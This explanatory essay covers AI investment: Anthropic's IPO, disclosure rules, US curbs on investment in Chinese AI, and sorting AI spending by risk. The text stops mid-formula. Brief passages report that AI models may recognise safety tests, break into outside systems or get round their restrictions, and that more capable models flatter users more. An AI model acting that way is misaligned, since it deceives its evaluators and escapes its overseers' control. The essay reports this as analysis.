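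Once the shares were trading, analysts argued mainly about growth. Morningstar estimated that a share was worth $92 if annual revenue grew nearly sevenfold in five years, and between $25 and $188 under other assumptions. Sceptics pointed to a price of about 40 times the past year's sales and to competition from cheaper open-source models.

No investor is known to have refused shares in Anthropic's IPO on safety grounds. The open opposition came from people who were not being asked to buy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that safety advocates signed a letter accusing Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", and that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over the danger, joined a protest outside its headquarters. New York City's comptroller asked for a delay but did not announce that his funds would refuse the shares.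 Some funds may have declined to buy without saying so publicly, but they would have been easy to replace. The investment firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its 20-year history, according to WGCU.

Many later buyers will not have made a decision about Anthropic. The analysis firm Intropic expects index funds to buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. If that means 30 per cent of the shares sold in the offering, it comes to about $28 billion at the offer price.

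### What can one listing show?

Anthropic's listing shows that a company can warn of human extinction and still carry out the largest share sale on record, but it doesn't show whether the warnings lowered the price. If investors would have paid 2 per cent more without them, the warnings cost the company's owners about $30 billion. Nobody could detect that loss in the table above, because daily price changes were sometimes much larger, including a fall of about 9 per cent on 20 November and a rise of 15.9 per cent on 30 November.

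Researchers can isolate the effect of an announcement only if it is news, and Anthropic's was not. Amodei had talked about catastrophe for years, the draft with the same phrase had been in the press since September, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had speculated about how lawyers would word the warning more than six weeks before it was published. Investors who took the danger seriously could already have lowered their offers.

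A researcher would also need a similar company that listed without such warnings. SpaceX listed five months earlier, but it also has a rocket business, which makes it harder to compare. OpenAI is the natural comparison, but it has not published a prospectus.

A better test may still be possible, using the futures contracts that let traders bet on Anthropic's share price before the listing. *Anthropic: Was Krypto-Futures jetzt zum Börsengang verraten*, published by cash.ch, reports that the market for these contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges was about 170 days old by mid-November, so they were trading when the prospectus came out. Someone could compare their movement over those hours with that of other AI shares, but nobody appears to have published the comparison. It would be a rough guide, because the people who trade these contracts are not necessarily those who buy the shares. SpaceX's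 contracts, for example, stood at about $176 on a morning when its shares opened at $150. Anthropic's contracts fell by up to 21 per cent after 4 November, in step with AI shares generally.

Even with perfect data, researchers might find that the most serious warning, that AI could cause human extinction, has no effect on investment, because investors can't escape extinction by choosing a different asset. Mowshowitz notes, in discussing Anthropic's bonds, that bonds and shares perform identically if AI kills everyone.

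A danger that would ruin only Anthropic gives investors a reason to move their money to other companies. In the earlier example of a growing company, investors' required return was 4 percentage points above the growth rate. If they come to believe the company has a 1 per cent chance each year of a safety disaster that bankrupts it, the gap widens to 5 points and the share price falls by a fifth. A 1 per cent yearly chance that AI kills everyone gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares, although it might make them save less and spend more. An investor who cares only about returns should therefore react to news about lawsuits, fines and bans, and hardly at all to news about extinction.

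Some investors may have found the warnings attractive. A company that warns that its models could soon automate AI research is also telling investors that it has an extremely valuable product. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News describes AI's potential and its enormous risk as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

More specific safety news came after the listing. MarketBeat, whose reports are written by software, lists a headline from around 30 November that Amodei had moved the start of training for the next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, it would reduce the company's value by about 1.3 per cent, or $19 billion, at an 11 per cent required return. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival in the meantime. The shares rose that day, but index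 funds were about to buy them and one analyst had published a high estimate of December revenue, so any effect of the delay is impossible to isolate.

### A rating that moved savings

Better evidence comes from cases where many companies or funds had to disclose the same thing on the same date. In March 2016 Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds on sustainability, using scores for the companies each fund held. It ranked each fund against others of the same type and gave five globes to the top tenth and one globe to the bottom tenth.

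Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, tracked money moving into and out of American funds over the next 11 months. Savers had no such rating before, so the globe ratings probably caused any sudden difference in flows between high-rated and low-rated funds. Funds with one globe lost about 6 per cent of their assets compared with funds in the middle, and those with five gained about 4 per cent. Altogether, more than $12 billion left the one-globe funds and more than $24 billion entered the five-globe funds.

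Savers responded to the globes and largely ignored the more detailed scores that Morningstar published beside them. In an experiment, people expected funds with five globes to earn higher returns, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that these funds did. Some of the money therefore probably moved because savers mistook an ethical score for a forecast of returns.

The flows were large for fund managers but small for the companies in the funds. They came to about $36 billion out of more than $8 trillion, or less than half a per cent. If investors with that share of all wealth refused to hold AI-linked shares, the boycott model used earlier implies that the return other investors demand would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. The real effect on companies would be even smaller, because a saver who moves from a one-globe fund to a five-globe fund still owns many of the same companies.

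The effect also did not last. *Sustainability or Performance?* (Nickolay Gantchev, Mariassunta Giannetti and Rachel Li, 2024) found that fund managers bought shares with high sustainability scores to win more globes and attract savers. Those purchases performed badly. Eventually the ratings stopped affecting where savers put their money, and the managers stopped trading to improve them.

### Safety records that made mines safer

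In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress then required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, and to file a Form 8-K if an inspector found an imminent danger. The federal mine-safety regulator already published these records on its website, so the law only brought them to the attention of people who read company accounts.

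In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Both groups faced the same inspectors and the same public anger after the explosion. If injuries had fallen from 100 to 90 at the other mines and from 100 to 78 at the SEC-reporting ones, the fall of 10 in both groups would reflect general changes, and the further fall of 12 at the SEC-reporting mines could reflect the disclosure rule.

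Safety citations fell by an estimated 11 per cent and injuries by an estimated 13 per cent. Output per worker fell by about 1 per cent, as one would expect if the mines slowed down to work more carefully. Companies report their own injuries, so managers under pressure might have left some out. Federal inspectors write the citations, which makes that figure harder to manipulate. But the owner of Upper Big Branch was a listed company, and inspectors or journalists may have watched other listed miners more closely after the disaster there.

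Investors did react to some of the reports. Share prices fell when companies announced imminent dangers, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, which suggests many investors had never looked at the regulator's website. Managers may therefore have improved safety without a large withdrawal of money, partly because they expected investors to notice.

A British rule had a similar effect on pollution. From 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a main stock market had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance*, by Benedikt Downar, Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), compares these companies with other European ones. It uses emissions from plants in the EU's carbon-trading scheme, where outside checkers verify the figures and the authorities publish them for each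 plant. As with the mines, much of the information was already public, though a reader would have had to add up the emissions from each company's plants.

The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins (the share of sales left after the direct costs of production). The data cover only plants in the trading scheme, so a company that moved production to Asia would appear to have cut its emissions. Britain also began charging its power stations an additional carbon tax in April 2013, so the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the comparison removes the effect of that tax.

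### Conflict minerals: when buyers leave

Disclosure can also drive business away from a dangerous place without making it safer. The conflict-minerals rule that Congress ordered in 2010 requires companies to find out whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from Congo or its neighbours and, if so, to investigate whether the trade funded armed groups.

In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Yong Kim and Gerald Davis (2016) examined reports by more than 1,300 companies on the minerals in their products. Almost 80 per cent admitted that they could not determine the minerals' country of origin, and only 1 per cent could certify their products as conflict-free with confidence. Investors who wanted to avoid the worst companies therefore had almost no information to help them do so.

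Many of the companies' suppliers took the simpler course and stopped buying from the region before the first reports were due in 2014. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that armed groups then looted civilians more often. The groups had lived partly by taxing mines, and they robbed villages instead when the mines lost their customers. Fighting also moved towards gold mines, because gold is easier to smuggle. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) estimated that the law more than doubled the probability of infant deaths in villages near the affected mines, where families had lost income.

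The Congolese government banned mining in its eastern provinces for six months from September 2010, so not all of this harm is due to the American law. The longer-term effects may also be better. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024), Bok Baik and colleagues link the reports to more responsible sourcing and less conflict in mining areas.

Customers of AI laboratories could react as the mineral buyers did. If Anthropic were listed and had to publish embarrassing incidents, while OpenAI was private and did not, a cautious customer might move to OpenAI even though its record would be harder to see. A rule that covered all frontier developers, listed or not, would avoid this.

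### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Investors will move their money in response to a disclosure only if it is simple enough to act on quickly and they have somewhere else to invest. For a disclosure to change managers' conduct, it needs to include a figure that they can improve and would be embarrassed to see get worse. The mine owners had such a figure. Anthropic's managers can't do much about a sentence saying that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and it will read the same next year whether the company becomes more or less careful.

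| Case | Comparable numbers | Easy alternative | Known baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund ratings | Yes, one to five globes | Yes, another fund of the same type | Yes, similar funds | Savings moved for a time |
| Mine safety | Yes, citations and injuries | Yes, familiar safety measures | Yes, federal records | Injuries fell by 13% |
| UK emissions | Yes, tonnes of gas | Partly, energy saving and cleaner fuel | Yes, verified plant data | Emissions fell by 8% |
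| Conflict minerals | No, most companies could not trace them | Yes, buying elsewhere | Weak | Many buyers left and some violence rose |
| Frontier AI | Few | Some for managers, few for investors | Weak | Not yet known |

The comparable numbers in frontier AI mostly concern money. Revenue, losses and compute commitments mean the same thing at any laboratory that publishes them. Safety results are harder to compare, because laboratories choose many of their own tests and models may recognise the tests. Incident counts make a laboratory that searches its records thoroughly appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look, because it will find more break-ins by its models. The mining figures avoid much of this problem because federal inspectors visit every working underground mine at least four times a year. Outside evaluators with access to every laboratory could do something similar for AI.

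Investors have few alternatives. A saver who disliked a fund's one-globe sustainability rating could choose from hundreds of similar funds, but in late 2026 Anthropic is the only specialist frontier laboratory on the stock market. An investor who wants a safer laboratory must choose between a hyperscaler, for which frontier AI is one business among several, and a private company. A listing by OpenAI in 2027 would give investors a second specialist to choose from. Managers can respond more directly, by delaying a training run, tightening security or paying for more outside testing. These measures might prevent an accident of the kind that has already happened, but nobody yet knows which measures would prevent a loss of control over a much more capable system.

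Mines had decades of accident records against which to judge each year's results. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so investors can't tell whether a laboratory that has never had one is careful or lucky. Records of smaller failures, such as models breaking into outside systems or getting round their restrictions, are only beginning to accumulate. Laboratories could publish counts of these failures in their annual reports, along with the number of tests behind each count. Evidence from mines and emissions suggests that this would be more likely to change how a laboratory behaves than how much money it can raise.

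## What happened when the United States sorted AI investments by risk?

The United States has barred its investors from certain private deals with Chinese AI companies since 2 January 2025. There is little sign that this has slowed Chinese AI. Much American venture capital had left China before the rule took effect, and Americans can still buy Chinese technology shares on stock exchanges. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to stop sorting Chinese AI companies by risk and to ban private investment in nearly all of them.

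The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) is a national-security rule. It carries out an order that President Biden signed in August 2023 to address the threat from "countries of concern", so far only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Under the rule, an American fund can invest any amount in a laboratory in California or Paris, however dangerous its models, but the same investment in Shanghai may be illegal.

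In his order, Biden warned about both American money and the "intangible benefits" that often come with it, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). A venture investor may introduce a start-up to customers, help it recruit and advise its managers, and a Chinese state fund could replace the investor's money more easily than this help.

### How an investor sorts a deal

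Investors classify their own deals and have 30 days after completion to report any that are reportable, as Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) explains. No official approves these investments in advance. Investors are also responsible for facts they would have learned through a reasonable inquiry.

The rule binds "US persons". According to Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound*, a US person is any American citizen or permanent resident, any company set up under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States. An American partner in a London fund must therefore stay out of the fund's decision on a forbidden deal, even though the rule doesn't bind the fund. American companies are also responsible for the foreign companies they control.

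The rules apply only if the company receiving the money has ties to China and does one of the listed kinds of work in AI, chips or quantum technology. A holding company in the Cayman Islands can also count if it gets more than half of its revenue or profit from such a Chinese company.

The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, new business operations in China and some stakes in foreign investment funds. It covers an ordinary loan only if the lender gets something an owner normally has, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board.

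If the deal passes all these tests, its treatment depends on what the company's AI is for and how much compute was used to train it. Either factor alone can make a deal forbidden or reportable, and a deal that qualifies as both is forbidden. A deal is outside the rule only if it meets both conditions in the last row.

| Treatment | Use of the AI system | Calculations used in training |
|---|---|---|
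| Forbidden | Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences |
| Reportable | Designed so that it could serve those purposes, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots | More than 10²³ |
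| Outside the rule | Anything else | 10²³ or fewer |

The Treasury set the reporting threshold at the lowest level it had proposed, according to the legal news site National Law Review. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train, which would exceed that threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for a ban.

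### A venture fund buys into a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a Boston venture fund wants to pay $20 million for new shares in a Shanghai company that makes chatbots for shops and schools. The fund is a US person, the company is Chinese and the deal is a purchase of shares. None of the listed uses applies, so the fund has to work out the training compute. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

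where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and a token is a word or part of a word. If the company's largest model uses 40 billion parameters and learned from 12 trillion tokens, it took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. The fund can buy the shares but must report the deal.

A year later the company finishes training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. The fund can no longer buy new shares in the company, but it can keep the ones it has, because the rule judges each purchase by what the investor knew, or should have known, when the deal closed. The fund's first $20 million may have helped pay for the model. If the company was already working on it at the time of the first deal, the fund's lawyers would have had to consider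 whether that deal was forbidden too.

The AI model that most alarmed American investors fell below the compute threshold for banned investments. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 and released it 18 days after the rule took effect. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. If DeepSeek had been selling shares, the compute threshold would not have stopped an American from buying them, though the buyer would have had to report the investment.

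### What the exceptions let through

The most important exception is for publicly traded shares, which Americans can buy in any amount as long as they get no rights beyond those of an ordinary small shareholder. Mutual funds and index funds have a similar exception. Funds managed by Vanguard, BlackRock and Fidelity increased their stakes in Alibaba in 2025 despite objections from members of Congress, according to the Hindustan Times article *U.S. Clamps Down on Investment in Chinese Tech Companies*. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, which are among China's most capable.

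This exception makes sense if the aim is to keep new money from Chinese laboratories, since Alibaba receives nothing when investors trade its shares. But it also makes private investment in Chinese AI more attractive to investors outside the United States. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $1 billion between them. An investor from Beijing or Abu Dhabi who buys into such a company before it lists can hope to sell to American index funds afterwards, and will pay more for the shares as a result.

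Americans can also invest up to $2 million in a foreign fund that buys into Chinese AI companies, or more if the fund promises in its contract not to use their money for those deals. The promise may not reduce the amount those companies receive. Suppose a Singapore fund has $200 million, including $50 million from an American pension fund, and plans to put $60 million into Chinese AI. It can take the whole $60 million from its other investors and invest the American money elsewhere.

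The rule also exempts money that Americans had committed to funds before it took effect. Venture funds usually draw on these commitments over several years, so American money could keep reaching Chinese laboratories long after January 2025.

### Why the Treasury wants to drop the categories

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence budget legislation. The Act extended the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, where sanctions already stopped most American investment. It also lets the president bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in particular Chinese companies in defence or surveillance technology. The president could use that power to block some of the investment that the exception for listed shares allows.

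The Treasury published its proposed rules under the new law on 22 October 2026. They would forbid covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. The rules call AI "super intelligence", a term that President Trump in September ordered agencies to use, but they are not limited to advanced systems. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) predicts that they will cover most companies based in China that have an AI-enabled product.

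| Investment | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Private shares in a company whose model took 10²⁶ calculations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Private shares in a company whose chatbot took 10²⁴ | Reportable | Forbidden |
| Private shares in a company whose shopping assistant took 10²² | Outside the rule | Forbidden |
| Private shares in a company that sells an app built on someone else's model | Depends on how far it changes the model | Forbidden if the app extends what the model can do |
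| Private shares in a bakery that uses a ready-made chatbot in its own office | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| Listed shares in any of them, without special rights | Allowed | Allowed |

The Treasury's explanation is that no single measure can now distinguish advanced models, and that intended uses have become "more challenging to isolate". DeepSeek succeeded with about a third of the compute that would trigger a ban, which supports the first point. Uses are hard to isolate because a model that summarises customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages, and the investor can rely only on what the company says about how it will use the model.

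Another difficulty appeared in spring 2025, when Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Manus's AI agent ran on other companies' models. Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked about the deal, and that Benchmark's lawyers had concluded the rule did not cover it, partly because Manus did not train its own model. The proposal would count a company as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model.

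The COINS Act doesn't require the flat ban the Treasury has proposed. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that Congress let the Treasury set technical limits for both reportable and forbidden AI. The Treasury could have lowered its compute threshold or added a list of named laboratories. Instead it proposed a rule that is easier to apply but would stop many harmless investments, such as one in the shopping assistant. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been lenient on technology controls. The Treasury has asked for alternatives and is taking comments until 7 December. The law requires final rules by 13 March 2027, and the old categories apply until those rules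 take effect.

Under the proposal, investors could also ask the Treasury for a non-binding opinion on a live transaction, and would have to consider any warning it had given them about a company. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that the Treasury could force investors to sell what they had bought illegally.

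The Treasury has announced one fine so far. An American company paid $200,000 for failing to report that a subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) dates the fine to July, while A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) dates its announcement to 7 October. The fine was more than twice the investment, which gives even small investors a reason to check the rules. A single fine is little evidence of how many forbidden deals go undetected.

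The European Union's approach is much less restrictive. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in AI, chips and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. The Commission wanted to find out whether these investments were creating a security risk before anyone decided on restrictions. Member states were due to report in full by the end of June 2026. The United States imposed restrictions before gathering this kind of information, and still has no good public figures on the investments it restricts.

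### Had American investors already left?

The best figures on American investment in Chinese AI stop three years before the rule began. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University counted 401 deals with American investors between 2015 and 2021. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised. This is an upper limit on the American share, because if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million.

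American venture investment in China then fell by 71 per cent, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. Rhodium's estimate for 2022 was only $1.3 billion, the lowest in ten years. It is probably lower than PitchBook's because Rhodium tries to count only the Americans' own contributions. These figures cover all kinds of start-up, not just AI companies, but the fall came a year before Biden's order and more than two years before the rule took effect.

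China's government had caused part of the fall in American investment in Chinese start-ups. In July 2021, Chinese regulators began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. They later required companies holding data on large numbers of users to pass a security review before listing abroad. Venture investors make most of their money when a start-up lists or another company buys it, so a Chinese start-up that might never list in New York was worth less to an American fund. Interest rates were also rising and China's economy was slowing.

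Some of the retreat may still have come from investors anticipating the rule. American politicians had been discussing limits on investment in China for years, and a fund that expects a ban won't buy shares it may have to hold for a decade. In June 2023, two months before Biden's order, the venture firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm. Comparing investment just before and after January 2025 would miss this kind of effect.

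American investment continued under the rule. In the first 21 months, the Treasury received about 100 reports from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. That is about 57 a year, the same as the yearly average in Weinstein and Luong's count. The match means little, because the Treasury's figure includes chip companies, leaves out companies with small models, and may count a deal several times if several Americans took part. The Treasury has not published the investments' total value.

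Chinese biotechnology could provide a better test. Biotech start-ups faced the same slow economy and many of the same political worries as AI start-ups, but the American rule did not cover them. If AI deals with American investors fell by 60 per cent after January 2025 and biotech deals fell by 40 per cent, the extra 20 points could be due to the rule. The comparison would be imperfect because investors' enthusiasm for the two industries also changed for other reasons. It would also have to use data from before October 2026, when the Treasury proposed to add biotechnology. No such study appears to exist yet.

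### Where Chinese laboratories got their money

Chinese laboratories found other backers, and most had done so before the rule took effect. Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, in the year to March 2024. Prosperity7, a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Zhipu the same year. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its research. In January 2025 the Chinese government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

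Profits matter even more, as they do in the United States. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is more than the total value of the deals with American investors that Weinstein and Luong found for a seven-year period.

An earlier ban shows how quickly domestic investors can replace American ones. In December 2021 the US government put SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, on a separate list of companies whose securities Americans may not buy, just before it was due to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime withdrew the offering and relaunched it without American buyers. It listed about two weeks late and raised roughly $740 million, with state-backed Chinese funds among the main buyers. The shares sold at the bottom of their original price range, 3.5 per cent below the top, so the ban seems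 to have cost the company very little.

Chinese frontier development doesn't appear to have slowed either. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Some American companies now use Chinese models in their products. Holland & Knight cites a Reuters report that the administration has discussed making companies disclose this on their websites. One example given is an American company whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen.

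A steady gap doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, since Chinese laboratories might have caught up without it. But a shortage of chips is more likely to have slowed them than a shortage of money. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. DeepSeek has a rich parent company, though, and start-ups without one may have had more trouble raising money.

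It is also too early to judge the effect of losing American advice and contacts, which matter most to young companies. Hindustan Times reports that Lip-Bu Tan, now Intel's chief executive, spent decades investing American venture capital in Chinese chipmakers that later became central to China's plans. If the rule prevents a similar partnership, the effect on China's leading laboratories might not appear until the 2030s.

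### Would a rule for American laboratories work better?

American laboratories would find it harder to escape a similar rule on investment in them. When American investors left Chinese AI, others had to replace at most 37 per cent of the money, so they had to increase their own investment by at most 59 per cent. If American investors supplied 80 per cent of a laboratory's money and a rule stopped them all, the others would have to invest five times as much. Gulf states and other foreign investors might manage that for one laboratory, but probably not for several at once. The United States could also prevent this by forbidding the laboratory to sell them the shares, which it can't do to a company in Shanghai.

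The exceptions would matter more if the rule applied to investment within the United States. A copy of the current rule would cover private funding rounds such as OpenAI's $122 billion in March 2026. It would still let people buy Anthropic's listed shares, and it wouldn't restrict ordinary loans, most bonds or funding from the hyperscalers' profits. A laboratory that faced the ban would have a strong reason to list its shares quickly. Listing would at least make it publish its accounts, but the rule would then have changed who funds the laboratory more than how much money it gets.

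Training compute would be easier to check at American laboratories than at Chinese companies. An American venture fund has to rely on what a Chinese company is willing to tell it, whereas an American regulator could demand a laboratory's figures and compare them with its cloud contracts. There would be little doubt about the leading laboratories, whose largest models used far more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. Smaller developers would be harder to classify when their efficient models approach the abilities of much larger ones, as DeepSeek's did.

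Political support for a rule that took money away from American laboratories would be much harder to find. The COINS Act passed with large majorities of both parties because its supporters wanted America to stay ahead. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said that national security depended on it. Many of the same legislators would probably oppose a rule that held American laboratories back and cite China as the reason.

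The Treasury now proposes to solve the problem of sorting by banning private investment in every Chinese company that develops AI. American investors would lose some opportunities, but most of the other losses would fall on people in China. A domestic regulator could not do the same, because a ban at home would stop investment in start-ups that use AI to read X-rays or schedule deliveries, and few governments would accept that. A domestic rule would need categories that separate these companies from frontier laboratories.

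## Can AI investments be sorted into safe and dangerous, and how would the categories be gamed?

A regulator could separate frontier laboratories from most companies that use AI, because only a few organisations train the largest models. Separating safe from dangerous investment within a laboratory is much harder, because the same researchers, chips and techniques serve both purposes and the laboratory decides how to describe them in its accounts.

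Existing law doesn't define safe and dangerous AI investments. The EU's AI Act calls a system "high-risk" based on where people use it, such as in hiring or marking exams. A tool that sorts job applications can therefore be high-risk, while the frontier model underneath it falls under separate rules for general-purpose AI. An investor worried about catastrophe needs other definitions, and the same investment can meet more than one. A safety-relevant investment pays for work that makes AI less dangerous and that nobody would otherwise have done, such as independent testing of new models. A high-risk investment helps someone build more capable frontier systems or supplies the compute for them.

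Investors can't observe these effects in advance, so a rule has to rely on something easier to see: which company gets the money, what the company does, what the money is for, or how much compute the company uses in training.

### Four lines and four companies

The following four companies are hypothetical. A laboratory spends $10 billion a year, including $500 million on safety research, and has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. A chip maker gets 40 per cent of its revenue from chips for frontier AI. A cloud provider gets 15 per cent of its revenue from frontier laboratories. An evaluation firm with 50 employees tests models for dangerous abilities and gets 90 per cent of its revenue from laboratories.

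| Where the rule draws the line | Laboratory | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Evaluation firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: a published list of frontier developers | High-risk | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Activity: more than 20% of revenue from frontier AI | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Use of the money raised | Depends on the project | Unclear, since anyone may buy the chips | High-risk if it builds a laboratory's data centre | Safety-relevant |
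| Training compute: any model above 10²⁶ calculations | High-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

A list of excluded companies is the easiest rule to apply. But it treats a laboratory's safety research and its largest training run alike, so the laboratory gains nothing by reforming. It also leaves out suppliers such as Nvidia and Amazon, which few pension funds could afford to exclude for long.

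The European Commission's 2025 proposal for new fund labels sorts fossil fuel investments by activity. Its strictest category sets revenue thresholds of 10 per cent for oil and 50 per cent for gas, according to National Law Review's *SFDR 2.0* (2026). Oil sales appear in a company's accounts and mean much the same thing everywhere, which isn't true of frontier AI revenue. A percentage threshold also favours large companies. A cloud provider with $200 billion in total revenue could sell $30 billion of compute a year to AI laboratories and still pass a 50 per cent threshold.

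The evaluation firm fails the same test because its customers are laboratories, although it is the only one of the four whose main business is safety. A better rule would list kinds of work instead of kinds of customer. Regulators would still have to examine what the firm sells, since a good test of hacking ability is also good material for training a model to hack.

A training-compute threshold can be applied without judging a company's motives. But it covers only the company that trains the model, and all of a laboratory's chips and data centres may come from companies that the threshold doesn't cover. It can also catch a supplier for the wrong reason. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a free model released in 2024, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. A threshold of 10²⁵, which the EU uses for its strictest duties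 on general-purpose models, would classify Nvidia by that model and ignore the chips that earn most of its money.

Combining criteria would work better than relying on any single one. Regulators could use compute to identify frontier developers, collect contract reports from those developers' suppliers, and use a list of safety activities to classify firms that do nothing else. These measures would still not settle how much of a laboratory's own spending is safe.

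### Why safety and capability work overlap

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two results was better. They were working on the safety problem of getting systems to pursue goals that people find hard to write down. Companies later used the same method to turn language models into products. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. An accountant could reasonably record spending on this work as either safety or product development.

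A frontier laboratory could argue that almost everything it does counts as safe. Some dangers appear only in powerful models, and Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building them. If studying a frontier model is safety work, then training one is arguably a cost of that work.

Investments at the extremes are easier to sort. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does little for sales, and building a larger data centre doesn't by itself make anything safer. A label would have to classify the work in between, such as making models more accurate, more obedient and harder to trick.

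### Do safety tests measure safety?

A label could be based on the models' safety scores instead of the company's accounts. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the safety benchmarks then in use measured anything different from general ability.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the weighted average of the test results that varied most between models, called the first principal component. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

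| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a long text, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral judgement | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
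| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

A higher score means a safer model in every row. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests resembled additional capability tests. About half of the safety tests closely followed capability. A laboratory could improve those scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. This would mislead investors because, as the last three rows show, the more capable models had more knowledge of weapons and flattered users more.

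The formula behind a score can matter as much as the questions. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and says it is 90 per cent sure. Both are perfectly honest about their uncertainty. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p and says so, its score is

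$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

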